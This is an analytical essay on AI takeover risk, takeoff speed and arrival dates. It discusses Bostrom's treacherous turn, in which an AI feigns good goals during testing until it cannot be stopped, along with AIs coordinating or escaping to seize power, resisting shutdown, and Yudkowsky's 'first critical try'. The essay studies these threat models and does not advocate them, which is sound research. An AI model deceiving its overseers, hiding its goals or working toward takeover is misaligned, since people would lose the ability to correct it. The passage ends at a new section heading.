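A project with a large lead would not necessarily use it to take control. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought that people and their organisations hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. They dislike risking everything they have, they worry that a smaller group among them will seize power next, and they fear the damage a war would do. A single AI with unlimited ambitions would have no conspirators to fear, and with a large enough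 technological lead it might win with almost no damage. He called the result a "singleton", a world in which one decision-making agency is in charge at the highest level. A singleton could be a democracy or a tyranny, so it is not in itself a catastrophe, but it becomes one if the agency's goals are bad and nobody can replace it.

### Why the year drops out

This argument does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. Its quantities are all lengths of time or rates, such as the leader's six-month lead, a takeoff lasting a week, and the number of days capability takes to double. In the growth equation, the speed of improvement depends on how intelligent the system already is and how hard it is to improve, not on the date. If human-level AI arrived a century later, the leader and its rival would both reach each level of capability a hundred years later, and the gap between them would be the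 same. Bostrom wrote that a person could expect human-level AI to be a very long way off, or have no idea when it would come, and still be confident that progress beyond that level would be rapid.

The year in which an intelligence explosion happens can still affect the numbers that go into the argument. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, while the Soviet Union caught up on the atomic bomb in four, and Bostrom thought that globalisation and surveillance might shorten such gaps further. The price of computers and the number of well-funded rivals at the time also matter. He also thought governments were more likely to miss an intelligence explosion if it came soon, before the subject had become prominent. A writer could leave the date out by holding all of these fixed, but that is an assumption about how the world will change and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

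### What later evidence does to the picture

Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for some. They asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research, if the amount of hardware stayed fixed and only software improved.

Their toy model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made software efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish them in a month and a half. If the research needed keeps growing at that rate, each doubling is shorter than the last and the total time converges on eight months. If the next doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months, the one after that lasts four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Progress speeds up when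 each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last and slows down when it takes more.

This is Bostrom's equation in another form. Constant recalcitrance means each unit of intelligence takes the same effort. Going from 2 to 4 then takes twice as much effort as going from 1 to 2, so this case is exactly on the dividing line. Acceleration requires recalcitrance to fall, but research doesn't have to get easier in the ordinary sense. In the toy model, progress will still explode even if each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last.

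Eth and Davidson found from data on AI software that it had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown. In their model, this means progress would accelerate, and they thought dramatically better systems could follow within months. They also pointed out that the computing power needed to train a leading AI in 2025 could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, which supports Bostrom's suggestion of a hardware overhang. They thought it might be possible to overcome the two main obstacles, which were the limited computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train each new system.

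Their method also weakens parts of the older picture. They assumed no sudden jump in capability, only ordinary software improvements feeding back into research. The language models they described learn by predicting internet text, so they do much of their reading before they reach human level. Bostrom's Library of Congress argument was about an AI that had not yet done that reading. A project that can train a leading system also already uses a vast amount of hardware, so scaling it up a thousandfold is far harder than scaling up a program on a PC.

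Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth would be anywhere near so fast. Ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by vastly increasing the labour and capital it put into research. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's numerical example, in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that each doubling takes the same effort as the last. Bostrom partly conceded the point in an endnote, saying that inputs had risen and that software advances would have to make up the difference.

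The same figure is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion in general. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period. If the 18-fold rise in effort per doubling was spread evenly over them, each took about 14% more effort than the one before. On Eth and Davidson's test, progress fizzles only if the increase is more than 100%. The comparison shows that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion, but not that one would happen, because chips are not AI software and making them takes factories as well as researchers.

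Thorstad's other main worry is that rapid growth often levels off. A famous model once predicted that world population would reach infinity by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which is a good reason to keep p low until such evidence appears. But a decisive advantage does not require growth to continue forever, and ten doublings might well be enough.

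Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the delay between rounds of self-improvement, a kind of delay that was also important in Fermi's pile. Bostrom's curve goes to infinity only because the system reinvests its gains continuously. A real AI has to build and train its successor before the successor can help, and the paper calls the time this takes the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite, however large the gains. The curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

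Forethought thinks there is probably a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, but better training takes months and a new technology for making chips can take decades. With such a minimum, the growth rate would rise as machines replaced human researchers, level off at a much faster exponential, and eventually fall as the improvements ran out. The quickest rounds are unlikely to go far alone, because rewriting the software around an unchanged model soon stops helping. This is evidence against a takeoff of minutes to days, which would need most of the improvement to come from such quick rounds, but it is little evidence against a takeoff of months or years.

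AI already helps write the code for new AI systems, and leading companies talk about giving it a growing share of the work of building its successor. Forethought warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without any explosion, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace, as long as the largest gap in Bostrom's list.

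## Why MIRI held that there would be no second attempt

The risk of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, h, is high only if the leading AI is also likely to have bad goals and people cannot correct them once it is running. Engineers seldom get a complicated new machine right the first time, so they build one, watch it fail and build a better one. MIRI and Bostrom thought this method would stop working at superintelligence. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, explains that Bostrom expected a running AI to resist any change to its final goals, so its makers would have only one chance to choose them well.

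### The argument over testing in 2013

MIRI's staff defended this view at length in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the edited transcript of an October 2013 meeting. Karnofsky and Amodei, who had questioned Tallinn two years earlier, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, joined them.

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky would not trust any statistical guarantee that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky said he trusted such guarantees within their limits. If 1,000 random draws from a barrel had all been good, he would put the chance of a bad next draw below 1 in 1,000. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002.) But he said the guarantee would not cover an AI that passed 10,000 trials in simulation and then acted in the real world, because that last trial would be a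 draw from a different barrel.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code could permanently change what it was trying to do, so he called each rewrite "a potentially critical failure". If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like a mathematical proof at the core of the system, so that each rewrite would not add another chance of error.

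His other reason was that superintelligence would change conditions nobody had been able to vary before. Suppose programmers build an AI whose real goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, and 10,000 tests all show happy people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fill the universe with smiley faces instead.

Steinhardt thought this AI sounded "extraordinarily dysfunctional", and Amodei thought its model of the world was very brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well. The programmers would have misunderstood the AI, because they had only watched how it behaved. He argued that an AI can discover its false beliefs, since they lead to false predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, so an AI that wants paperclips could learn everything about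 the world and still want them.

Steinhardt also pointed out that the world changes all the time, so a system that broke whenever conditions changed would never become useful enough to worry about. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI's understanding to be robust, but it is less reassuring about its goals. When conditions change, the AI whose goal is smiles keeps working and pursues the same goal by a better method.

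On goals, Steinhardt expected an advanced AI to form a concept of what people really want, if only to predict them. The remaining problem would be connecting that concept to the AI's actions, and he thought developers would have strong incentives to solve it before anyone built superhuman AI. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, though he mentioned programs that learned drivers' preferences by watching them drive. Yudkowsky expected that still nobody would be working on the problem in 30 years.

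Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where failure is very expensive. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove that others have the right properties, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause errors. Yudkowsky thought AI would be harder because of self-modification and the change in conditions. Steinhardt objected to the comparison because space is a simple environment without "that much stuff" in it, so methods that work there may not work in messier places. All three agreed that AI was harder than a Mars mission, but Yudkowsky therefore wanted stronger guarantees, while Steinhardt wanted to rely less on formal proof.

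Karnofsky had argued in 2011 that better tools would make early work irrelevant. He now added that alignment might be incredibly hard, which was why he wanted to wait for an AI that people could experiment on. According to a summary approved by everyone present (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky answered that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, and that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them.

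This answer depends on speed, and so does another of Yudkowsky's remarks at the meeting. He said he would be "much more optimistic" if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on neat charts. He also said there were very few things people couldn't do in 200 years, including building a superintelligence that didn't believe in the number 17. So in 2013 he did not think alignment was beyond human ability.

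This need not be an admission that g, the risk if takeoff is gradual, was well below h. Gradual progress can still end in sudden disaster, as Bostrom's best-known argument about testing shows.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom told a story in which AI improves over years and decades. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at innocent people, but better software makes such accidents rarer, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then some researchers build a promising general system and test it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The system behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

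If a weak AI reveals bad goals, its developers can shut it down or change it. An AI with such goals therefore has reason to cooperate until nobody can stop it, and only then to act on those goals. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*. Developers would see good behaviour in tests whether the AI's goals were good or bad.

Suppose developers think an AI is equally likely to have good goals or bad ones. If a badly motivated AI would pass every test, then even 10,000 passes should leave their estimate at 50%. But if it had an independent 1% chance of failing each test, it would have only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 in a row. After 500 passes, the developers could put the chance of bad goals below 1%. The value of testing therefore depends on how often a badly motivated AI would slip up.

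Bostrom warned that an AI biding its time to strike was only one form the treacherous turn could take. An AI might let its developers shut it down, or malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they learned the wrong lesson and built a more powerful successor with similar goals. The turn could also come from an AI that at first had no plan to deceive anyone. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy would give helpful answers and earn money until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Yudkowsky's example of the smiles is similar.

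None of this requires a fast takeoff. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes the change to thresholds of ability, beyond which an AI can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. An AI could take twenty years to reach them. But a slow approach would probably give developers more chances to catch AIs that try to deceive them and do it badly. Whether this would help depends on whether the developers learned why the AIs had bad goals or only trained them to stop showing those goals.

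### The "first critical try"

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gathered these arguments into a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe. He argued that people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if misaligned. Such an AI might be able to design tiny self-copying machines and pay someone over the internet to mix the ingredients, or break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepted that people could learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, but they could not learn from a mistake that killed them.

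He still did not think the problem was impossible. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thought that if people could go back four years and try again every time an AI destroyed everything, they would find out in a hundred years which ideas worked.

That comes to about 25 attempts. Suppose each had a 10% chance of success, and people learned nothing from their failures. The chance that all 25 would fail is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%. With a single attempt, the chance of failure is 90%. Even people who are very bad at a task can therefore succeed through repeated attempts, as long as they survive each failure.

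The thought experiment of a century of unlimited retries also removes the time limit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having only one attempt. Yudkowsky thought the time limit came from competition, and guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five other projects would be able to as well. In the version of the list that MIRI later published, he wrote that either a time limit with unlimited retries or a single attempt with unlimited time would be a "terrifically humanity-threatening" challenge.

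### Three claims about a single attempt

People who say that humanity gets only one try at alignment may mean any of three things, which rest on different assumptions.

| Claim | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Does it need a decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| A failure would be irreversible | No | Yes, held by one AI or by several |
| Tests on weaker systems do not carry over | No, but a fast takeoff makes it more likely | No, but an AI that hopes for one has reason to hide its goals |
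| People would have no time to react | Yes | No |

Tallinn's "one-way transitions" belong in the top row. An AI that took thirty years to become unstoppable would then be as hard to stop as one that took a week. An AI could also do enormous damage in an afternoon, before anyone could react, and still be unable to prevent people from switching it off and rebuilding.

An irreversible risk isn't always frightening. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they couldn't learn from the mistake if the water were deadly. They don't worry, because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to teach them what they need. Carlsmith thought much of the worry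 about AI comes from the belief that this kind of practice won't work.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He thought Yudkowsky blurred this with a separate claim, which he rejected, that people can't learn from experiments and failures before then. They can build small models of alignment failures, for example, and try to meet standards for understanding how an AI works inside. He was more worried about institutions, because companies will probably be able to make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

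Karnofsky had called in 2013 for a laboratory in which people could experiment on real AI, but he later gave reasons to doubt the results of such experiments. His *AI safety seems hard to measure* compared studying weak AIs to studying human medicine only on lab mice. He thought that even if AIs at about the human level were safe, preparing for ones far beyond it would be like planning for first contact with aliens. Neither comparison assumes a fast takeoff, but a gradual one would help by giving researchers more intermediate steps, as if they could test on monkeys between mice and people.

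### Whether there has to be a critical try

Carlsmith defined a first critical try as the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Until then, people are safe from a takeover because AIs can't carry one out, but afterwards their safety depends on AIs choosing not to. He distinguished four kinds of advantage.

| Kind | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
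| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from any other AI | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together | Prevent AIs from coordinating, and depend less on AIs to restrain one another |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if many AIs sought power at around the same time, even without a common plan | Very hard, since preventing coordination is not enough |
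| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before there are too many |

On this definition, a first critical try is not inevitable. If power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, there may never be an AI that could take over alone. Carlsmith thought this was possible and worth working towards. But people may need one superhuman AI to guard against another, for instance to protect computers from a superhuman hacker. If all the guards could join forces, they would be in a position to take over together, even if none could alone. People might prevent this by blocking the channels AIs could use to plan together, or by relying on tools that have no goals of their own. Even so, Carlsmith thought some group of AIs would probably reach this position eventually if development continued without slowing.

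AIs could try to seize power at around the same time without conspiring. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a good opportunity at once, or one AI's attempt could encourage others. If two AIs escape in different countries six months apart, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second gets out, but they may not have if the escapes are only a few days apart.

Carlsmith also noted that the chance of success, if an AI tried, might rise gradually over a series of AIs rather than jump from zero to one. An AI with a 5% chance that tried anyway would probably fail and give people a valuable warning, but one that could judge its own chances well might wait.

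A fast takeoff makes a unilateral advantage much more likely, for the reasons Bostrom gave about leads. It matters less for the other kinds of advantage, which can arise when several projects advance together.

### Which arguments depend on a jump

A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability far larger than earlier progress would predict. One critic of *AGI Ruin* said that 13 of its numbered points, including the one about the first critical try, depend largely on discontinuities. Some of them do, but others hold without one.

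In point 10, Yudkowsky argued that developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that it still behaves well in dangerous ones, which are very different. Christiano replied that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises, so they never have to deal with such a large difference all at once. If he is right, most of Yudkowsky's argument fails unless intelligence jumps suddenly. A small part still holds, because no safe training run can include a real opportunity to take over the world.

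Point 13 is also much weaker if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky guessed that around half of alignment problems would appear only after AIs had begun to deceive people. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to the remaining problems. They would need time between the first deceptive AIs and the first unstoppable ones, which they would have only if progress was gradual enough.

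Yudkowsky made a different argument in point 26. He wrote that if researchers looked inside a medium-strength AI and saw that it was planning to kill everyone, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger AI that wasn't planning to. If their company stopped, he argued, a rival would destroy the world two years later. This argument assumes competition and a problem that takes more than two years to solve. It doesn't need a jump, and two years is far longer than a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

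Point 34 of "AGI Ruin" doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. In it, twenty superintelligences with different goals cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, which is Carlsmith's coordination case. No single AI has pulled far ahead in this scenario, and that is more likely after a gradual takeoff than a fast one.

The critic left out point 15, though it is explicitly about fast gains in capability. Yudkowsky expected such gains to break many safeguards at the same time. His example was humans, whom natural selection shaped to leave descendants, but who then developed contraception and other technology far too quickly for natural selection to respond. The example depends on how fast capability grows compared with the process that is supposed to correct it. For AI, that process includes human researchers, so a takeoff of several years might still be too fast.

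### What a missing retry does to h and g

A rough model can show how much the single attempt adds to each risk. Let q be the chance that alignment fails at a first critical try if people have had no useful practice. Suppose that a fast takeoff always leads to such a try and leaves no room for practice, so h = q. In a gradual takeoff, let d be the chance that a critical try of any kind happens, and s the share of the risk that practice on weaker systems removes. Then

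g = d × q × (1 − s)

The table uses q = 0.8, so h is 80%. The last column shows what g would be if people could survive one failure and try again, assuming the two attempts are independent and equally risky.

| Risk removed by practice (s) | Chance of a critical try (d) | g | g with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 72% | 52% |
| 75% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| 75% | 50% | 10% | 2% |

One retry would lower h by 16 points, from 80% to 64%, and g by 20 points in the top row, 16 in the middle row and 8 in the bottom row. Unlimited retries would lower all these risks to nearly zero. The lack of a second attempt therefore raises g as well as h, often by a similar amount. The gap between h and g depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems and on whether a critical try happens at all.

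Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about s. Christiano thought AIs might well seize power abruptly, and that the world could become unrecognisable within years or even months of feeling a large impact from AI. He still expected people to learn a great deal from practice. Yudkowsky expected fixes that worked on weak systems to break in a superintelligence, which implies a low s even if takeoff is gradual.

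But Yudkowsky and his colleagues also continued to expect a fast takeoff. In 2021, Tallinn and Yudkowsky discussed what Tallinn called a "pit of generality", which an AI can't approach too closely without going on to improve itself catastrophically. Yudkowsky thought this would very probably happen to an AI not very far above the human level, unless its makers could keep it correctable. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later summary, begins with the claim that AI able to do science would probably far surpass people "immediately (or very quickly)".

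Yudkowsky told Collier in 2025 that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, which fits a low value of s. His 2013 remark about disasters on neat charts suggests a higher value, but only if AIs fail where people can see them.

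## Whether a later arrival would have lowered the risk

A fast takeoff leaves people no time to learn once AI reaches human level, but it doesn't shorten the time they have before then. Those earlier years are especially valuable if it lasts days, because the safety work has to be finished before takeoff starts. If takeoff is gradual, researchers who are unprepared at the start may still catch up.

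Suppose the earlier curve, c(t) = 0.8 × exp(−0.02t), gives the risk from a fast takeoff that begins t years from now, and that practice during a gradual takeoff would remove three quarters of that risk. If AI arrives in 50 years instead of 20, the risk falls from 54% to 29% with a fast takeoff and from 13% to 7% with a gradual one. The delay lowers the risk by about four times as many percentage points when takeoff is fast.

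The common explanation uses a belief in fast takeoff to explain why the arrival date didn't matter, but taken alone, that belief ties the risk more closely to the date. The explanation needs a second premise. Perhaps safety research before arrival achieves almost nothing, however long people have for it. Or perhaps AI research always advances faster than safety research, so the safety work would be no nearer completion if AI arrived in 100 years than if it arrived in 20.

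### Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth

In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is short for Friendly AI). If technology were simply going to advance at a steady pace, he would still have called economic growth good. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and he suspected that growth helped the wrong side. His argument runs roughly as follows:

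1. Friendly AI probably needs a deep theory of how a system can keep its goals while it improves itself. Researchers have to build such a theory one insight at a time, each resting on the last.
2. Developers can put together an unfriendly AI from many pieces that different people work on at once. They can also use raw computing power in place of understanding.
3. Growth supplies more researchers and more computers, which help most with work that people can divide up.
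4. Slower growth therefore "lengthens the deadline" and gives safety researchers more time to finish.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He was reluctant to promote even his own ideas for raising economic growth, such as a grid of self-driving electric cars. But he didn't propose slowing the economy on purpose, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky.

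In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a version with numbers. He assumed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI 2,000, and that people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35 years. Dai thought the longer wait was better because it left more time for something to change.

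In both of Dai's cases, safety researchers have done 100 of their 2,000 units when unfriendly AI arrives. The extra 65 years add no safety progress, because everything in the example slows down together. The example assumes that AI research always outpaces safety research. A later arrival helps only if safety work can grow independently of the economy.

One commenter suggested that a later arrival could lower the risk, since the movement of people concerned about such risks was growing faster than the economy. If safety work grew by 6% a year whatever the economy did, researchers in an economy with no growth would finish their 2,000 units in about 82 years, well before the deadline. With 5% economic growth, they would have done little more than 100 units when AI arrived. Another commenter called this the strongest argument against growth, but pointed out that a richer world would probably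 make the movement grow faster too. Dai later became less sure of the whole argument.

Christiano rejected it. He thought it needed five separate claims to be true, and he did not see how anyone could give any of them a probability above one half. Yudkowsky replied with his own probabilities.

| Claim that Christiano thought the argument needed | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| The future depends above all on whether AI is Friendly | Between 5:1 and 10:1 in favour |
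| AI will arrive quite soon, and the relevant work has begun | Not needed |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals, and that theory is hard mainly because its steps must come in order (two claims) | Between 2:1 and 4:1 in favour, taken together |
| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how far AI work is done in parallel | 10:1 or better |

Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds as probabilities gives roughly a 50% to 66% chance that all five claims are true, while Christiano put that chance at less than 1%. Christiano estimated that even if all five were true, a 1% boost to one year's output would make the future only 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% worse after allowing for the chance that the claims are false. He guessed that the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

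Yudkowsky complained that anyone can make an event look impossible by splitting one route to it into a long list of conditions, and said he could do the same for a Moon landing. This is a fair complaint about the 1%, but it does less to answer the point about war, because an argument can be sound and still concern one of the smaller effects of growth.

His answer to the claim about timing is the most useful evidence. He didn't see why it mattered whether AI was coming soon. He wrote that eighty years "would not make me relax", although that much time would certainly be good news, other things being equal. He saw no obvious threshold beyond which there would be enough time. So he believed that a later arrival would lower the risk, but that even eighty years might well be too little.

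Yudkowsky then asked whether takeoff explained the whole dispute, since he expected a very fast one inside a single project and Christiano did not. Christiano gave that a fairly small probability. Even if it happened, he expected a better educated world to handle it better, because someone deciding whether to run a dangerous AI would be more likely to wait. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would just bring that decision forward and leave less time to think beforehand. Yudkowsky, who expected the fast takeoff, thus cared more than Christiano about lengthening the deadline. This is only one suggestive case, since they disagreed about many other things, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the common explanation without its second premise.

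Katja Grace, who later ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought Yudkowsky had the effect backwards. She argued that if the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several, without a newcomer having to start from scratch. Growth should therefore help most with the kind of work Yudkowsky was worried about. She compared it to slowing down time, because people can fit more into each year.

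Grace's argument depends on growth making researchers think faster, or at least giving them more time to think. Self-driving cars might free up some time, but a mathematician whose income doubles doesn't prove theorems twice as fast. If the main effect of growth is that companies can buy more computers, Yudkowsky's worry still holds.

### Which technologies Bostrom wanted first

In his fourteenth chapter, Bostrom argued that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. He called this *differential technological development*. It let him avoid forecasting dates, because people following this advice need to know which of two inventions they would rather have first, but not when either will arrive.

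The case for developing superintelligence early is that it would protect people from other dangers. Bostrom thought it would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. But people would be better prepared if it came later. He judged the background dangers low compared with the danger of the transition itself, so he leaned towards more preparation.

In Binder's (2021) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, people should keep waiting to deploy AGI as long as the yearly percentage improvement in safety is greater than the yearly risk of some other disaster. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, even slow safety research is worth waiting for. Binder was still surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational.

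A later arrival might not have lowered the risk if the background dangers are larger than they look. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 27*, reports an objection of this kind from Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10²² visible stars and no sign that anyone has colonised them, so at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a rogue superintelligence, which would spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. Something else would have to be stopping civilisations, perhaps before they build AI, and waiting would leave people exposed to it. The objection relies on a contested way of reasoning about where humanity finds itself, and the hard step may already be in the past.

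Bostrom applied his principle to computer hardware and concluded that faster progress was probably bad. It would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. It would also let small projects that cared less about safety build the technology, and it would create a larger hardware overhang, which would make the intelligence explosion faster. Grace notes that Bostrom saw one advantage in a faster explosion, which is that a single power would be more likely to prevail.

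On this account, cheap hardware both brings human-level AI sooner and makes its takeoff faster. If two human-level AIs arrived in the same year, one because chips had become very cheap and the other because of a brilliant idea, the first would be more likely to take off quickly. Bostrom therefore opposed faster hardware partly because it would leave fewer years before AI arrived and partly because it would speed up the takeoff.

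Bostrom was less certain about brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulations might inherit human values, and their abilities might be easier to predict than those of AI. But humans often behave badly, and research on emulation could produce a brain-inspired AI that nobody understood. Even if emulations arrived safely, people would probably still face a second transition when AI overtook the emulations. Suppose AI would carry a 40% risk if it came first. If emulation carries a 15% risk and cuts the later risk from AI to 30%, the chance that at least one of the two goes wrong is still about 40%. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition less dangerous, but was unsure whether it would lower the total risk.

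He also considered ways of making people smarter. In Betz's account of the arguments, enhancement is one possible path to superintelligence, which counts against it, but smarter people would be better able to solve the control problem. Muehlhauser expected enhancement to do harm overall, mostly because he accepted Yudkowsky's argument about growth. Enhancement would speed up work on both superintelligence and the control problem, so its effect depends largely on which gains more.

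The same chapter contains a less obvious argument for starting AI research early. It assumes that society will prepare seriously only once a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. An effort that starts sooner starts from more primitive technology and takes longer, so people have more time to prepare. If one effort begins in 2020 and takes 50 years, while another begins in 2060 and takes 20, the second produces superintelligence 10 years later, in 2080, but leaves 30 fewer years for serious preparation. The arrival date is then a poor guide to how well prepared people will be, and a later date could even be worse.

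Most of Bostrom's advice in the chapter is based on the *impersonal* view, which gives weight to everyone who might live in future. He accepts that the interests of people already alive favour speed, because they would otherwise die within a century or so and advanced technology might save them.

### Putting a price on delay

In 2026 Bostrom worked out what that second view implies. He assumed that people have 40 years left to live on average, that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, and that a failed one would kill everyone at once. He also assumed that the risk of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. He calculated the delay that would give people now alive the longest lives on average. The table shows some of his results.

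| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |

Under Bostrom's formula, if waiting is worthwhile at all, the risk at which people should stop waiting depends on how fast safety improves, not on the initial risk. It is about 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, 19% if it falls by 10%, and 3% if it falls by 50%. These levels are so high partly because the calculation ignores everyone not yet born. Bostrom said in a comment that he would not argue that this was the right view, all things considered. In 2003 he had shown that if future people count too,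 even a very long delay can be worth it to reduce existential risk.

The common explanation requires the case in the top row of the table, where years of research leave the risk unchanged. In every other row, launching an AI later makes it safer. Bostrom tried rates of progress from zero to 99% a year without arguing that any of them was right, so his results aren't evidence of how fast the risk falls, though they show how much depends on that rate.

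In a more detailed version, Bostrom let the rate of progress change over time. Before human-level AI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners, so he expected moderate progress. Once they have the real system and hold it back from full use, they can test it directly and get it to help with the work. He expected very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and a slowdown after that. He summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that in many cases the best plan was to reach human-level AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive and then pause before launching it.

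This partly restores the case for the common explanation. If safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk in each year before human-level AI arrives, and half of it in the first year afterwards, that first year lowers the risk by as much as about thirteen and a half of the earlier years combined. A takeoff lasting days would eliminate that year of research, unless the developers had first managed to stop at human level. Someone who believed this could care more about the speed of takeoff than about whether AI arrived in 2040 or 2050, though the later date would still lower the risk.

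Bostrom's 2026 advice also conflicts with what he wrote about hardware in 2014, when he thought that reaching machine intelligence sooner was probably bad. He may not have changed his mind about the risk, since the earlier judgement took the impersonal view and the later one did not. He had already said in 2014 that whether faster progress is better depends on which view one takes. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, found the case for going faster abhorrent in present circumstances.

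### Unknown dates and unimportant dates

A person who has no idea when AI will arrive can still think that ten more years would help. Bostrom seems to have thought both in 2014. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) called it difficult to predict how long human-level machines would take. The last chapter of his book is called "Crunch time" and opens with a section titled "Philosophy with a deadline", which suggests he thought the amount of time left mattered.

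Yudkowsky's remarks from 2013 fit the same pattern. He wanted AI to arrive in 2055 instead of 2035, and he would have welcomed eighty years without feeling safe. Neither he nor Bostrom said how quickly the risk would fall, but a slow decline would fit what Yudkowsky wrote. If the risk started at 90% and each year of research removed 0.5% of the remaining risk, it would be 81% after 20 years and 60% after 80. Someone who thought the two arrival times equally likely could put the risk at about 70% without mentioning a year, and still have good reason to want the later one.

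That curve is shallow because the research is hard. The speed of takeoff determines whether people get another chance to learn once human-level AI arrives, but it doesn't affect how much they achieve in the decades before. Someone equally convinced that takeoff would be fast, but who expected research to halve the risk every ten years, would estimate the risk at about 23% after 20 years and below 1% after 80.

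## Whether recorded estimates follow takeoff speed or arrival date

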